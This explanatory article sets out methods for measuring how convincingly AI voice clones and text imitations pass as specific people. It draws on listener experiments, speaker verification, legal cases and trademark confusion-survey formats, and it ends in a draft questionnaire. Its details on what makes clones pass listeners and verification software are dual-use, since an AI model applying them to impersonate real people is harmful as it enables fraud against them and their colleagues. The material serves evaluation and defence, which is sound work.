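# Measuring how well AI systems can impersonate specific individuals

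## What counts as a convincing impersonation

Given recordings of a person's voice or an archive of their messages, an AI system can speak or write as that person, producing sentences they never said or wrote. This is impersonation when the result is meant to pass as the person's own. The real person is the target, the AI-made speech, text or video is the imitation, and anyone who has to decide whether it comes from the target is a judge. An impersonation is convincing to the extent that judges accept the imitation as coming from the target. Its pass rate is the share of encounters in which they do.

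In a hypothetical case, Tom Reyes, who works in accounts, gets a voicemail that appears to be from Helen Marsh, the finance director, asking him to pay a new supplier before five o'clock. The voice is a clone, made by software that modelled it on recordings of Helen and then read out a script. Tom may accept it at once, while a colleague who shares an office with Helen may not. A bank's caller-verification software may also accept the clone, and may reject the real Helen when she has a cold.

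*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) mentions a commercial service that offers this kind of cloning for as little as $5 a month. Developers of such products therefore need to know, before release, how easily a customer could pass as somebody who never agreed to it. Banks need to know whether a clone can pass their voice checks. Fraud investigators have to work out who spoke on a recording, and courts may have to decide whether an advertisement in a familiar voice led the public to think a celebrity had taken part.

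The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces an indictment over a scheme that resembles Tom's voicemail on a large scale. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), prosecutors allege that between July 2024 and February 2026 the group called employees, used AI to imitate their chief executive's voice or image, and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The supposed executive then referred the employee to lawyers at large international firms, whom the group also impersonated. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million, including about $2.7 million from a bank in Rhode Island. These are allegations, and the three defendants are awaiting extradition. Even if a court upheld all of them, we could not calculate the clones' pass rate from the losses, because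 they leave out every employee who hung up.

### Seeming human, sounding alike and predicting opinions

Impersonation is easy to confuse with other abilities that researchers measure in AI systems, such as seeming human. The Turing test measures this by having a judge exchange written messages with hidden partners and say which is the machine. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for a human in 73% of games. Those judges had no particular person in mind. A voicemail in a warm, natural voice that is not Helen's would do well on a test of seeming human but would not fool Tom.

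Impersonation differs from resemblance because it includes a claim about who is speaking. Two people can sound alike without either pretending to be the other. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on pairs of recordings built around the voices of 100 public figures. When the recordings came from two real people of the same gender, age bracket and accent group, listeners still answered "same speaker" 26% of the time. An impersonation can also succeed with little resemblance, for example when a phone line is bad and the caller mentions the correct supplier.

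"Digital twins" are language models given data about one person so that they will answer questions as that person would. Wellyanto and colleagues report a test by Peng and colleagues of twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the person's own at only 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even a twin that scored 0.9 might give itself away to someone who knows the person, for example by writing in full paragraphs when the person usually sends four words and no capital letter. An impersonation can also be convincing without matching the person's opinions, as when a fraudster only needs to imitate their manner for thirty seconds.

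### Four questions about one voicemail

Someone who asks whether a voicemail is really from Helen may want to know whether it sounds like her, whether a machine made it, whether she is the one speaking, or whether she authorised it. The answers to these questions are surprisingly independent of one another and depend on how the message came about.

| How the voicemail came about | Does it sound like Helen? | Did a machine make it? | Is Helen the one speaking? | Did she authorise it? |
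|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen leaves it herself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helen leaves it from a train, with a heavy cold | Perhaps not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helen's assistant uses a clone that Helen set up for such messages | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fraudster uses a good clone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster uses a poor clone | No | Yes | No | No |
| A gifted mimic does her voice | Yes | No | No | No |
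| A fraudster replays an old message of hers | Yes | No | Yes, months ago | No |

In Tang and Groh's study, listeners who heard two separate, genuine recordings of the same person judged the recordings to be of different speakers 31% of the time. A person's voice varies from one occasion to the next, and listeners who do not know it well often mistake this variation for a change of speaker.

Experiments also show that a cloned voice can sound like its target and still sound synthetic to many listeners. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and tested two separate groups of listeners. The 304 listeners in one group heard pairs of clips and said whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" on 83% of trials. The other 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each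 was real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 61% of the clones. A recent review of voice evidence, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), mistakenly attributes both results to the same listeners. The error matters a little because nobody in the experiment judged a clone to be both the target's voice and artificial.

Conversely, Tang and Groh point out that a clone may be indistinguishable from a real recording but not sound like the person it copies. Tom would then hear a stranger who sounds human and says she is Helen.

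Similarity to Helen's voice cannot settle whether she is the one speaking. According to Yang and colleagues, a disputed recording may closely match known recordings because the known person spoke, or because a system reproduced what it had learned from that person's speech. An investigator has to weigh both explanations, along with the possibility that another speaker has a similar voice.

Authorisation depends even less on how the message sounds. The assistant's clone and the fraudster's clone could be the same audio file, so Tom can only find out whether Helen approved the message by ringing her on a number he already has. An evaluator can ask people whether they *believe* she approved it, and that belief may be just what matters in a legal dispute, but their answers are evidence only of what the public believes.

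### Three ways of measuring

The confusion survey, which comes from trademark law, measures whom people believe to be the source of what they have seen or heard. Surveyors present the imitation to a sample of people who might plausibly encounter it, in much the way they would ordinarily encounter it. For the voicemail, this could mean playing the message to a few hundred employees and asking who they think left it. (Surveyors may ask this openly about a single item or show the disputed item with the original, and the two formats have different weaknesses.) The result is the percentage who name Helen, compared with the percentage who name her after hearing a matched message without the features that point to her. The survey counts people's beliefs whatever the reason for them, so those who name Helen may include both employees who recognise the voice and employees who reason that only the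 finance director would chase an invoice.

In a detection experiment, judges try to tell genuine items from imitations, which the experimenter has mixed at random. Tang and Groh's listeners heard a reference recording of one speaker, a short beep and then a second recording, and said whether both came from the same speaker. Barrington and colleagues ran a real-or-AI task, in which listeners heard one clip at a time. Both tasks measure how often judges give each answer for each kind of item, and therefore how often they are correct. The first task would test whether the voicemail sounds like the same speaker, and the second whether it sounds real, so "listeners were fooled" is ambiguous unless the report also names the task. Judges in a real-or-AI task also know that some of the clips are fake, and Barrington and colleagues played theirs two examples of each kind beforehand, so those listeners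 had more warning than Tom gets.

Speaker verification uses software instead of human listeners to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. A bank might use it to compare a caller with recordings that the customer made when signing up. As Yang and colleagues explain, the software extracts acoustic measurements from each recording, condenses them, in most modern systems, into a list of numbers (a speaker embedding), and compares the lists. The result is a similarity score, and the software accepts scores above a threshold set by the operator and rejects scores below it. A high enough score shows only that this program, at this threshold, accepts the voicemail as Helen's. It does not establish that she spoke, because a good clone also resembles her earlier recordings closely enough to score high. Speaker verification does not check for signs of synthesis either, which requires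 separate software, called spoofing detection, that decides whether a recording is synthetic or genuine, whoever is speaking.

The software is faster and cheaper than human listeners, but if it accepts an impersonation, we can't assume that a person would too. Tang and Groh compared eleven speech models with their listeners' judgments and found useful but limited agreement. The best model accounted for 61% of the variation that any model could have explained.

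### Chance, error and comparison

An impersonation score should be compared with the chance level, the score a judge would get by guessing. In a forced choice, where the judge must pick one of several candidates, the chance level is one half with two candidates and a quarter with four. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three acquaintances play a game in which one person chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same friend, and had to pick the real one. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), a result that guessing could easily have produced. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 73%, so the game does not prove that people can't tell a real acquaintance from an impersonator. But the human impersonators, typing for a $10 prize, fooled the judges in 43% of rounds, so a machine that fools half its judges should not impress us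 too much.

Accuracy can also fall below chance, as average accuracy did in a test reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Listeners often took AI voices for human and human voices for AI. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, which current synthesis can reproduce. Listeners who rely on misleading cues will do worse than if they had guessed, though with only 16 excerpts, a few misleading ones could account for much of the result.

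A judge can make two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. Suppose Tom is judging whether voicemails from Helen are real or AI-made clones. He can accept a clone as genuine, or he can call a genuine message a clone, which is a false alarm. If he distrusts every voicemail, he will catch every clone even if he can't tell real voices from cloned ones, and he will score exactly 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. Researchers use a measure called d-prime to assess how well a judge can distinguish two kinds of item, separately from any bias towards one answer.

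The listeners in the real-or-AI task accepted 39% of the clones as real and called about 33% of the genuine recordings AI-generated. If an office received 1,000 voicemails, ten of them clones, staff who judged like these listeners would catch about six of the clones and mistake more than 320 genuine messages for clones.

Software makes the same two errors. It can let a fraudster into Helen's account (a wrong acceptance) or lock Helen out of it (a wrong rejection). Raising the threshold for acceptance reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, so engineers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common.

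Even when both errors are reported, a score means little on its own. Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same speaker" for 59% of the pairs that joined a real recording with a clone of the same person. They gave that answer for only 69% of genuine pairs from separate recordings and for 26% of pairs of different people, so the clones had covered about three quarters of the distance from a stranger to the real person. That is a much stronger result than comparing 59% with a coin flip would suggest. If the strangers had been easier to tell apart, such as a man of seventy instead of another woman of Helen's age and accent, the 26% would presumably have been lower and the same clones would have looked better.

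The comparison also has to come from the same experiment. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues answered "same" far more readily than those in Tang and Groh's study. The median listener did so on every trial with two genuine clips of one speaker, on 83% of trials with a clone, and on 11% of trials with two different people whose voices were similar. Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from the recordings. Barrington and colleagues used speakers who had recorded themselves answering a series of prompts in a web application, whereas Tang and Groh took clips from separate public interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh instead used two segments of one recording, "same" answers rose from 69% to 91%. We therefore can't tell which cloning system is the better impersonator by comparing the 83% with Tang and Groh's 59%.

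## Choosing the targets, the judges and the comparison

A pass rate depends on whom the system imitated, who judged the result and what the judges compared it with. An evaluator has to make these choices before writing any questions, and the simplest way is to start by writing down the claim that the test should support. To support the claim "This service can clone ordinary customers well enough to fool their families", the evaluator needs many private individuals as targets and their relatives as judges. For "Viewers of this advertisement will think the actor took part", the evaluator needs one famous target and judges who might see the advertisement, few of whom will have met the actor.

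### Targets

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, much of it by or about famous people, so an evaluator who chooses a famous target can't tell how much of the imitation comes from that training. The model has little information about a private person beyond the samples the evaluator supplies. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, point out that many earlier studies imitated canonical authors, politicians or celebrities, whose large public record may make them easier to copy. A good imitation of a famous person is therefore weak evidence that a model can imitate a private one.

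One study's targets were 100 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. Each of six language models, all available in January 2026, read three of a person's reviews and then wrote a new one about a different kind of product. A program measured how much the new review's style differed from that of the three originals. An imitation counted as a success if the difference was below the threshold that best separated pairs of genuine reviews by one author from pairs by two authors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

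Even these rates are probably too high for reviewers in general. From 2,144 people with at least six reviews, the researchers chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style, and they found that this consistency was the most reliable predictor of a successful imitation. The choice was reasonable, because nobody can judge whether a text matches a person's style if that style changes from one review to the next, but it limits the claim to people who write consistently.

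Copying also helps explain Gemini's lead. With minimal instructions, it produced 743 sentences that matched a sentence in the samples word for word, compared with 58 matches between two sets of reviews by the same human authors. When a second prompt told it not to copy, the count fell only to 690. Evaluators should therefore keep the samples and search the imitations for reused sentences. Whether copying undermines the test depends on the claim being tested. A fraudster who pastes in Helen's old phrases may well fool Tom, but that would be poor evidence that the model had learned how she writes.

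The system should be given about as much material on the target as the impersonator in the claim would have. A stranger might find a few reviews and a short video online, while a former partner might have ten years of messages.

The number of targets limits how far a result generalises. With one target, an evaluator can't separate a good system from a person who is easy to imitate. Strangers can judge many targets in one study, as they did with 220 cloned voices in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues. Acquaintance judges are much more expensive because every target needs a new set of them. A study with 100 targets and seven acquaintances for each would need about 700 judges. This is probably why studies with acquaintance judges so often have only one target, and why that target is sometimes one of the researchers.

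Targets should also agree to take part, and their consent may not be enough when the material includes other people's words. The message archive used in the Personal Imitation Game belonged to one of the researchers, but it contained conversations with 2,949 people who had not explicitly agreed to its use. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names, let only the archive's owner see the other people's messages, and destroyed the processed archive when the study closed.

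### Whose beliefs the claim is about

Trademark surveys must question the right people, and this strict rule applies directly to choosing who judges an impersonation. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), written for US court judges, explains that a surveyor must first define the population, meaning everyone whose beliefs the survey is supposed to describe. Courts exclude surveys of the wrong people or give them little weight. In one case, about software that police departments use for digital evidence, the survey should have questioned potential buyers but questioned people who used photographs in law-enforcement work and had no influence on buying the software. In another, the surveyor questioned children who played with a toy instead of the parents who bought it.

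More often the sample overlaps with the population but doesn't match it. Suppose Helen's firm has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom can release payments, and the evaluator wants to know how many of those 50 would accept the cloned voicemail. The figures below are invented.

| Group of employees | Number | Share who would accept the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Can release payments and work closely with Helen | 10 | 20% |
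| Can release payments but hardly know her | 40 | 70% |
| Cannot release payments | 950 | 80% |

The correct answer is 60%, because 30 of the 50 people would accept the clone, 2 from the first group and 28 from the second. An evaluator who tests only Helen's close colleagues will report 20% and conclude that the firm is fairly safe, while one who tests the whole firm will report 79%.

The second mistake is easier to repair. If the evaluator recorded who can release payments, the answers of those 50 people are still in the data and give the correct 60%, but no analysis can recover the answers of people the evaluator never asked. Diamond and colleagues also consider including too many people the lesser problem, provided that the surveyor can pick out a large enough group of the right ones.

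Sometimes the direction of the error is at least clear. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey about the design of a running shoe that questioned people at running events. These people probably knew more about shoes than most buyers, so the survey would have overstated how widely the public recognised the design. In a dispute over two similar-looking painkillers, however, the plaintiff surveyed only users of its own product, and nobody could tell whether they were more or less likely to be confused than other buyers.

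A test that plays a cloned celebrity voice only to fans could overstate how many people would think of the celebrity, because fans will probably recognise whom the voice is meant to be more often than the general public would. It could also understate how many people would believe that the celebrity really spoke, because fans may notice more quickly that something is off.

### How well the judges know the target

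An experiment with text messages shows how much the choice of judges can matter. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 messages from about ten years of one volunteer's private chats to imitate the volunteer in five ways. All five used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba. One method fine-tuned the model, adjusting its internal parameters by training it on the messages. Two left the model unchanged and retrieved relevant material from the chats for each reply. The other two combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

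The volunteer and the five systems then answered the same 60 prompts. Thirty were everyday conversation, such as asking what news the person had seen recently. The other 30 asked for opinions, such as whether the person cared more about facts or opinions when reading the news. For each prompt, judges saw the six replies in shuffled order and ranked them by how plausible each was as the volunteer's own. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none were immediate relatives. Five were strangers, who received a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

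The strangers ranked one of the retrieval methods above the real person. The acquaintances put the real person first most often, ahead of the best imitation method, which combined fine-tuning with retrieval. If the judges had had no preference, the probability of differences at least this large (the p-value) would have been about 0.00000005 for the strangers and 0.006 for the acquaintances.

Strangers and acquaintances also disagreed about which system was best. Acquaintances ranked the retrieval-only methods lowest, including the one that strangers had preferred to the volunteer. A developer who tested only on strangers would have chosen a system that the volunteer's acquaintances found among the least convincing.

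One of the published examples suggests why. The volunteer was asked to choose between big cities and a slower life in smaller ones, and picked big cities with a brief reason. The method that strangers liked best produced a reply that also favoured big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A friend may recognise the volunteer's bluntness, but a stranger who knows only the volunteer's education and job has no reason to prefer the blunter reply.

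The comparison also has a weakness. The strangers had a profile of the volunteer but no samples of the volunteer's writing, so they could judge only which reply suited a person of that description. Their preference for the AI's replies does not show that the AI imitated the volunteer's style well. Strangers who had read a page of the volunteer's real messages would have been more like Tom, who has never met Helen but can read her earlier emails.

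The study has other limits. Its one target may have a texting style that outsiders find unconvincing, and someone who texts in full, balanced paragraphs might produce a different result. The p-values are calculated as if every ranking were independent, although 60 rankings by one stranger reflect only one person's taste. With five strangers, two or three who like longer answers could account for much of the preference. The five imitations also came from the same model and may have shared faults that made the real reply stand out.

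The model's size matters most for the acquaintances' result. Acquaintances could spot imitations by Qwen2.5-7B, but that model is far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and they might not spot better imitations. In the Personal Imitation Game, which used a larger model, friends did not identify the real person clearly more often than chance. The gap between acquaintances and strangers is more reliable evidence, because both groups did the same task with the same systems, but it still needs to be replicated with more targets and judges.

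Guo and colleagues also varied how much of the archive their best method could use. The overlap in wording with the volunteer's real replies grew as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then levelled off. They measured the overlap with software, and nobody has shown that friends would notice a difference between replies based on two years of messages and replies based on eight.

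An older experiment compared judges by how well they knew the target's work instead of by their friendship with the target. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing.

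The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, well above chance but far below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, experts chose at least one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants performed close to chance.

The ordinary participants were asked to find the answer of an "actual human philosopher", not Dennett's in particular, so the results can't be read as a smooth rise with expertise. The similar scores of experts and blog readers also raise the possibility that both groups picked out the better philosophy without recognising anything peculiar to Dennett. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is several generations old, but the design is still useful. The machine beat Dennett on two questions,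 and an impersonator who can generate four answers will send only the best one, so evaluators should report results item by item.

Evaluators who want to compare judges in this way need to measure familiarity, preferably before the judges see any imitation. Guo and colleagues used the length of the friendship, which is easy to record but crude. In the Personal Imitation Game, both friends rated how close they were and the researchers averaged the two ratings, so that one person's high rating alone did not make a friendship count as close. Closeness is still a poor guide to whether a judge knows the particular thing being tested. Tom may know Helen's writing well from years of email but have heard her voice only twice.

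For voices, the evaluator can check directly whether judges recognise the target. In a small pilot reported in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first played 17 listeners genuine recordings of two people they knew, and planned to exclude anyone who failed to recognise the speakers from the similarity analysis. The listeners then compared pairs of recordings, some of which included clones. They gave familiar voices lower similarity ratings than unfamiliar ones (3.56 against 3.93 on a seven-point scale), but were no more accurate with familiar voices at judging whether two recordings came from the same person. However, the familiar and unfamiliar voices belonged to different speakers, so the difference in ratings may reflect those four voices rather than familiarity. A stronger design would play the same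 voices to people who know them and people who don't.

Fans who serve as judges need to be tested on how well they know the target, because following a celebrity can mean anything from watching every video to having once liked a post. For *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) recruited followers of two social media creators. Participants had to identify the creator's real name and stage name and to have watched or listened to the creator's content within the previous three months. Of the 208 people who started the survey, 65 remained, although some of the others were lost because of blank answers or failed attention checks. Such strict screening ensures that the judges know the voice, but the results then describe committed followers, who may be a small part of an advertisement's audience.

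### What to compare the imitation with

The table lists the main options, with the result that would count in the system's favour and the claim it would support.

| Compared with | Favourable result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The real target | Judges choose the imitation as often as the target | These judges can't tell the two apart |
| A human impersonator | Judges choose the imitation more often | The system imitates the target better than this impersonator does |
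| A generic AI voice or text | Judges accept the imitation as the target more often | The material about the target makes the system more convincing |
| A clone of somebody else | Judges respond differently to the two clones | The response depends on whose voice it is, and not only on the sound of cloning |

The most demanding comparison is with the real target, provided the judges know enough to recognise the target. Imitations can even score higher than the real person, as they did with the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study, but this usually means that the judges are applying a stereotype, which the imitation matches better than the target does.

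Comparing a system with a human impersonator shows what AI adds to an existing risk, since people were sending emails in their bosses' names long before language models. Wellyanto and colleagues warn that beating a human impersonator, beating the target and being indistinguishable from the target are different claims. A system can easily beat a bad mimic and still be nothing like the target. The impersonator should therefore suit the claim being tested. Wellyanto and colleagues used friends of the target, who know habits that an outside fraudster would have to research. For Helen's voicemail, a stranger reading a script over a bad phone line might be a more relevant comparison.

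To test whether the personal material has any effect, the evaluator can include generic AI text, produced by giving the same model the same prompt but no information about the target. If judges accept this text as often as the impersonation, they may be responding to fluency or to a plausible topic. Personal material can add little to a model's accuracy. For example, Wellyanto and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues' survey-based digital twins predicted people's answers only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual. All five of Guo and colleagues' methods used the volunteer's messages, so their experiment can't show how much those messages contributed.

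A generic AI voice copies nobody and may also be less realistic than a voice clone, so comparing the two mixes identity with realism. Kuch and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two clones. Their 65 participants watched an animated character speak once in the cloned voice of a creator they followed and once in the cloned voice of a stranger, with the same face and words. Participants rated the character's personality, and the researchers compared these ratings with the participants' earlier ratings of the creator. The familiar voice brought the character's ratings closer to the creator's on only one trait, extraversion, and only slightly. If the researchers had used only the creator's clone, they could not have separated the effect of the creator's identity from that of synthetic speech.

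The other items in a test also change how judges respond to the real recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 recordings of real people to two groups of 50 listeners and asked whether each voice was human or AI-generated. One group heard the recordings mixed with generic AI voices and called them human 81% of the time. The other group heard them mixed with clones of the same speakers and did so only 62% of the time, apparently because good fakes made listeners doubt the real voices too.

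The clones' score also changed depending on which other voices listeners heard. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time when the only other voices were real. In a further experiment that added generic voices, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same clone audio files human 70% of the time, compared with 72% for real recordings and 39% for the generic voices. A developer could therefore raise a clone's pass rate by adding worse fakes to the test, so a published rate should come with a list of what else the judges heard.

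## Writing a confusion survey about a person

After choosing the target, the judges and the comparison, an evaluator has to decide what to ask. If the interviewer asks "Is this Helen?", people who had not thought of Helen may say yes. Someone asked "Who is this?" may answer "Helen" but mean that it is a bad impression of her. Trademark surveyors have worked on both problems for about fifty years, and most use one of two formats named after court cases.

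### The lamp and the soft drink

Union Carbide sold batteries and flashlights under the name Eveready. When a Chicago importer called Ever-Ready put its own name on lamps and small light bulbs, Union Carbide sued, and its surveyor had interviewers show one of the lamps to 1,009 people. The trial judge recorded the questions in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc* (Marshall, 1975). Interviewers first asked "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?", then "What makes you think so?", and finally asked people to name any other products "put out by the same concern".

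Only six people (0.6%) named Union Carbide, but 551 (54.6%) answered the last question with batteries or flashlights. Buyers can believe that a lamp comes from the company that makes their batteries without knowing that company's name.

Marshall gave the survey little weight. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1976 and treated the 54.6% as strong evidence of confusion. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, wrote in a 2023 history of these surveys in The Trademark Reporter that courts now regard the lamp survey as the gold standard. In the Eveready format, surveyors show people one item and ask an open-ended question about who puts it out, without naming the company that complained.

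Marshall's objections are still useful to anyone who adapts the format. In a parallel survey about the bulbs, about 600 of 1,014 people answered "Ever-Ready" and explained that they had read it on the packet, so their answers were not evidence of confusion. Another 179 said at first that they didn't know who made the bulbs. When interviewers asked about other products, 48 of them said batteries or flashlights, and the surveyor counted them as confused. The question may just have reminded them of a famous brand.

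The Squirt format comes from a dispute between the makers of Squirt, a grapefruit soft drink, and Seven-Up, which had launched a drink called Quirst. An appeals court decided the case in 1980. As Swann describes the survey, people in Chicago heard radio advertisements for both drinks, while people in Phoenix heard only the two names. Interviewers asked whether the drinks were "put out by the same company or by different companies", and what made people think that.

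In Phoenix, 61 of 476 people (13%) said "the same company". Another 53 (11%) said "different companies", but the trial court counted them as confused too because of the reasons they gave. The appeals court accepted the resulting figure of about 25%. Swann considers this a mistake, which seems right, since the trial court nearly doubled the result by overriding people's answers.

Surveyors have since fixed many of the format's problems. They usually show the original product first and then the disputed one among several others, so that the disputed pair is less obvious. They also offer a "don't know" option and tell people not to guess.

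### Choosing a format

Swann chooses between the formats according to where people would compare the two marks. The Eveready format suits a mark that people already remember, so that seeing a similar one can bring it to mind. The Squirt format suits a less familiar mark that people see close to its imitator in the market, while they still remember whichever they saw first. People who neither remember the original nor see the two close together have almost no opportunity to confuse them.

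Helen's colleagues already know her voice, so a survey about her voicemail should use the Eveready format. The Squirt format would suit a little-known financial adviser whose genuine videos appear in the same social media feed as AI-made advertisements that copy her, because viewers who had never heard of her could see both within a day.

The Eveready format can work even if the target isn't famous. Swann cites an experiment by the survey expert Hal Poret on Kix, a breakfast cereal that only 3% of people named unprompted. Poret still found 25% confusion between Kix and an invented snack bar called Kixx. But people read those names, and a voice may be harder to identify than a written word. An evaluator can check this by playing a genuine recording of the target to a small pilot group. If few of them can identify the speaker, few will name her when they hear a clone, however good the clone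 is.

The Squirt format can create confusion that doesn't exist outside the survey if people would never otherwise come across both items. In a 1989 case about Workforce socks, sold at Sears, and Workforce jeans, sold at Gap, a survey presented the two together and 35% of people said they came from the same company. Gap's expert, Hans Zeisel, studied how many shoppers knew the names and were likely to come across both products, and estimated that the real likelihood of confusion was below 1%. Opposing sides hired the two experts, but the gap between their figures is too wide to ignore. Before using the Squirt format, an evaluator should find evidence that people see the genuine and imitated material together, for example that one common search brings up both.

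The table adapts the two formats to three kinds of imitation.

| Imitation | Eveready format | Squirt format |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Play the voicemail. Ask "Who, if anyone, do you think is speaking?" | Play a genuine recording of the target. After a short break, play four voicemails, one of them the clone. For each, ask "Is this the person in the first recording, somebody else, or don't you know?" |
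| Video | Show the video in a feed, with its usual caption. Ask "Who, if anyone, do you think the person in this video is?" | Show a genuine video of the target, then a feed with several others, including the imitation. For each, ask "Is this the person in the first video, somebody else, or don't you know?" |
| Written message | Show the message without a name, address or signature. Ask "Who, if anyone in particular, do you think wrote this?" | Show some of the target's genuine messages, then four unsigned ones, including the imitation. For each, ask "Did the writer of the first messages write this, did somebody else, or don't you know?" |

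In the Squirt versions, interviewers follow each answer with "What makes you think that?" Respondents can answer "the same" without knowing who the target is, so this format can work for targets they don't recognize. The evaluator should choose the other items before seeing any results, because three voices that sound nothing like the target would make the clone stand out as a match.

The Squirt format will probably be more informative for most written messages. Few people could name a colleague from four unsigned sentences, but many have that colleague's earlier emails in their inbox and can compare them. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the complete email would fool Tom, the sender's name and address should stay, and the result will measure the whole message rather than its style alone.

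A video may copy a person's face, voice or both. If an advertisement shows an actor's face with somebody else's voice, "Who is this?" and "Who is speaking?" can have different correct answers, so an evaluator who cares about both the face and the voice should ask about them separately.

### What a court needs to know

Someone who hears a clone of a singer's voice in an advertisement may believe that the singer is performing, that the singer allowed the advertiser to use the voice, or only that the voice resembles the singer's. Different laws treat these beliefs differently.

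The Lanham Act, the main US federal trademark statute, allows people to sue for false endorsement when a business uses their identity in a way that is likely to make consumers think they sponsor or approve its goods. *Who Owns an AI Celebrity?* (Cravens and Stott, 2026) recounts the leading case involving a voice, which long predates AI cloning. The makers of a Doritos commercial deliberately chose a singer who could imitate Tom Waits, and in 1992 an appeals court recognised Waits's false-endorsement claim because listeners could believe that he had performed in the advertisement or approved it. A survey for such a claim therefore has to count respondents as confused if they think the voice is the person's own or that the person authorised its use, but not if they think only that it sounds like the person.

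But a confusion survey can't help when the claim fails for another reason. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that people working for Lovo, an AI voice company, bought recordings from them for $1,200 and $400 without identifying the buyer. The buyers promised to use Lehrman's recordings only for research and Sage's only internally. The actors alleged that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, and that they found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast.

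In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) assumed for the ruling that these allegations were true and still dismissed the federal trademark claims. The ruling does not rule out trademark protection for voices or require the speaker to be a celebrity. But a trademark has to identify the source of goods or services, and the actors' complaint did not show that their voices did this. Clients paid for the voices themselves as a product. Oetken compared the case to an earlier one about a baseball calendar, whose photographs of Babe Ruth identified its contents but not its publisher.

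Oetken therefore did not consider confusion, and a survey in which every listener named Lehrman would not have saved the claim. A survey showing that the public treats a feature as a sign of where a product comes from might have helped, since the opinion lists consumer studies among the usual evidence of this.

The actors' claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection law survived. So did their claims under the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbids businesses to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken held that this law covers AI clones. The claims under it depended on whether people could recognise the actors. Their evidence included statements from voice-industry professionals and Lovo's own boast that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. That was enough at an early stage, when the actors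 only had to make a plausible case. If the parties later disputed whether ordinary listeners recognised the clones, a survey could test this.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act also depends on recognition. According to Cravens and Stott, it covers "readily identifiable" simulations of a person's voice. A listener can recognize a voice as Helen's and still be certain that she neither spoke nor agreed to its use. An answer such as "it's a fake of Helen" may therefore be useful evidence under the Act, even though it would count against a claim of false endorsement.

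The NO FAKES bill, a proposed federal law, would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness and would cover certain highly realistic digital replicas. The 2025 version also required a replica to be "readily identifiable" as the person. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the current bill on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026), and it was still not law at the start of October.

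### A draft questionnaire

Survey researchers have run Eveready and Squirt surveys in many disputes over names, packaging and product designs. Adapting these surveys to AI imitation is a proposal, and evaluators should pilot the wording below before relying on it. The actors in the Lovo case supported their claim to be recognisable with statements from professionals, not a confusion survey. Listeners in experiments by Barrington and colleagues and by Tang and Groh answered a question much like the one in a Squirt survey, but they compared isolated clips and did not represent the audience for any particular product or message.

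The draft uses Helen's voicemail and the Eveready format.

**Screening.** The evaluator needs employees who can release payments, but shouldn't reveal that the survey is about payments or about Helen. The relevant task can go in a list:

- "Which of these, if any, do you do in your job?" (Approve payments to suppliers; arrange travel; recruit staff; order equipment; none of these)
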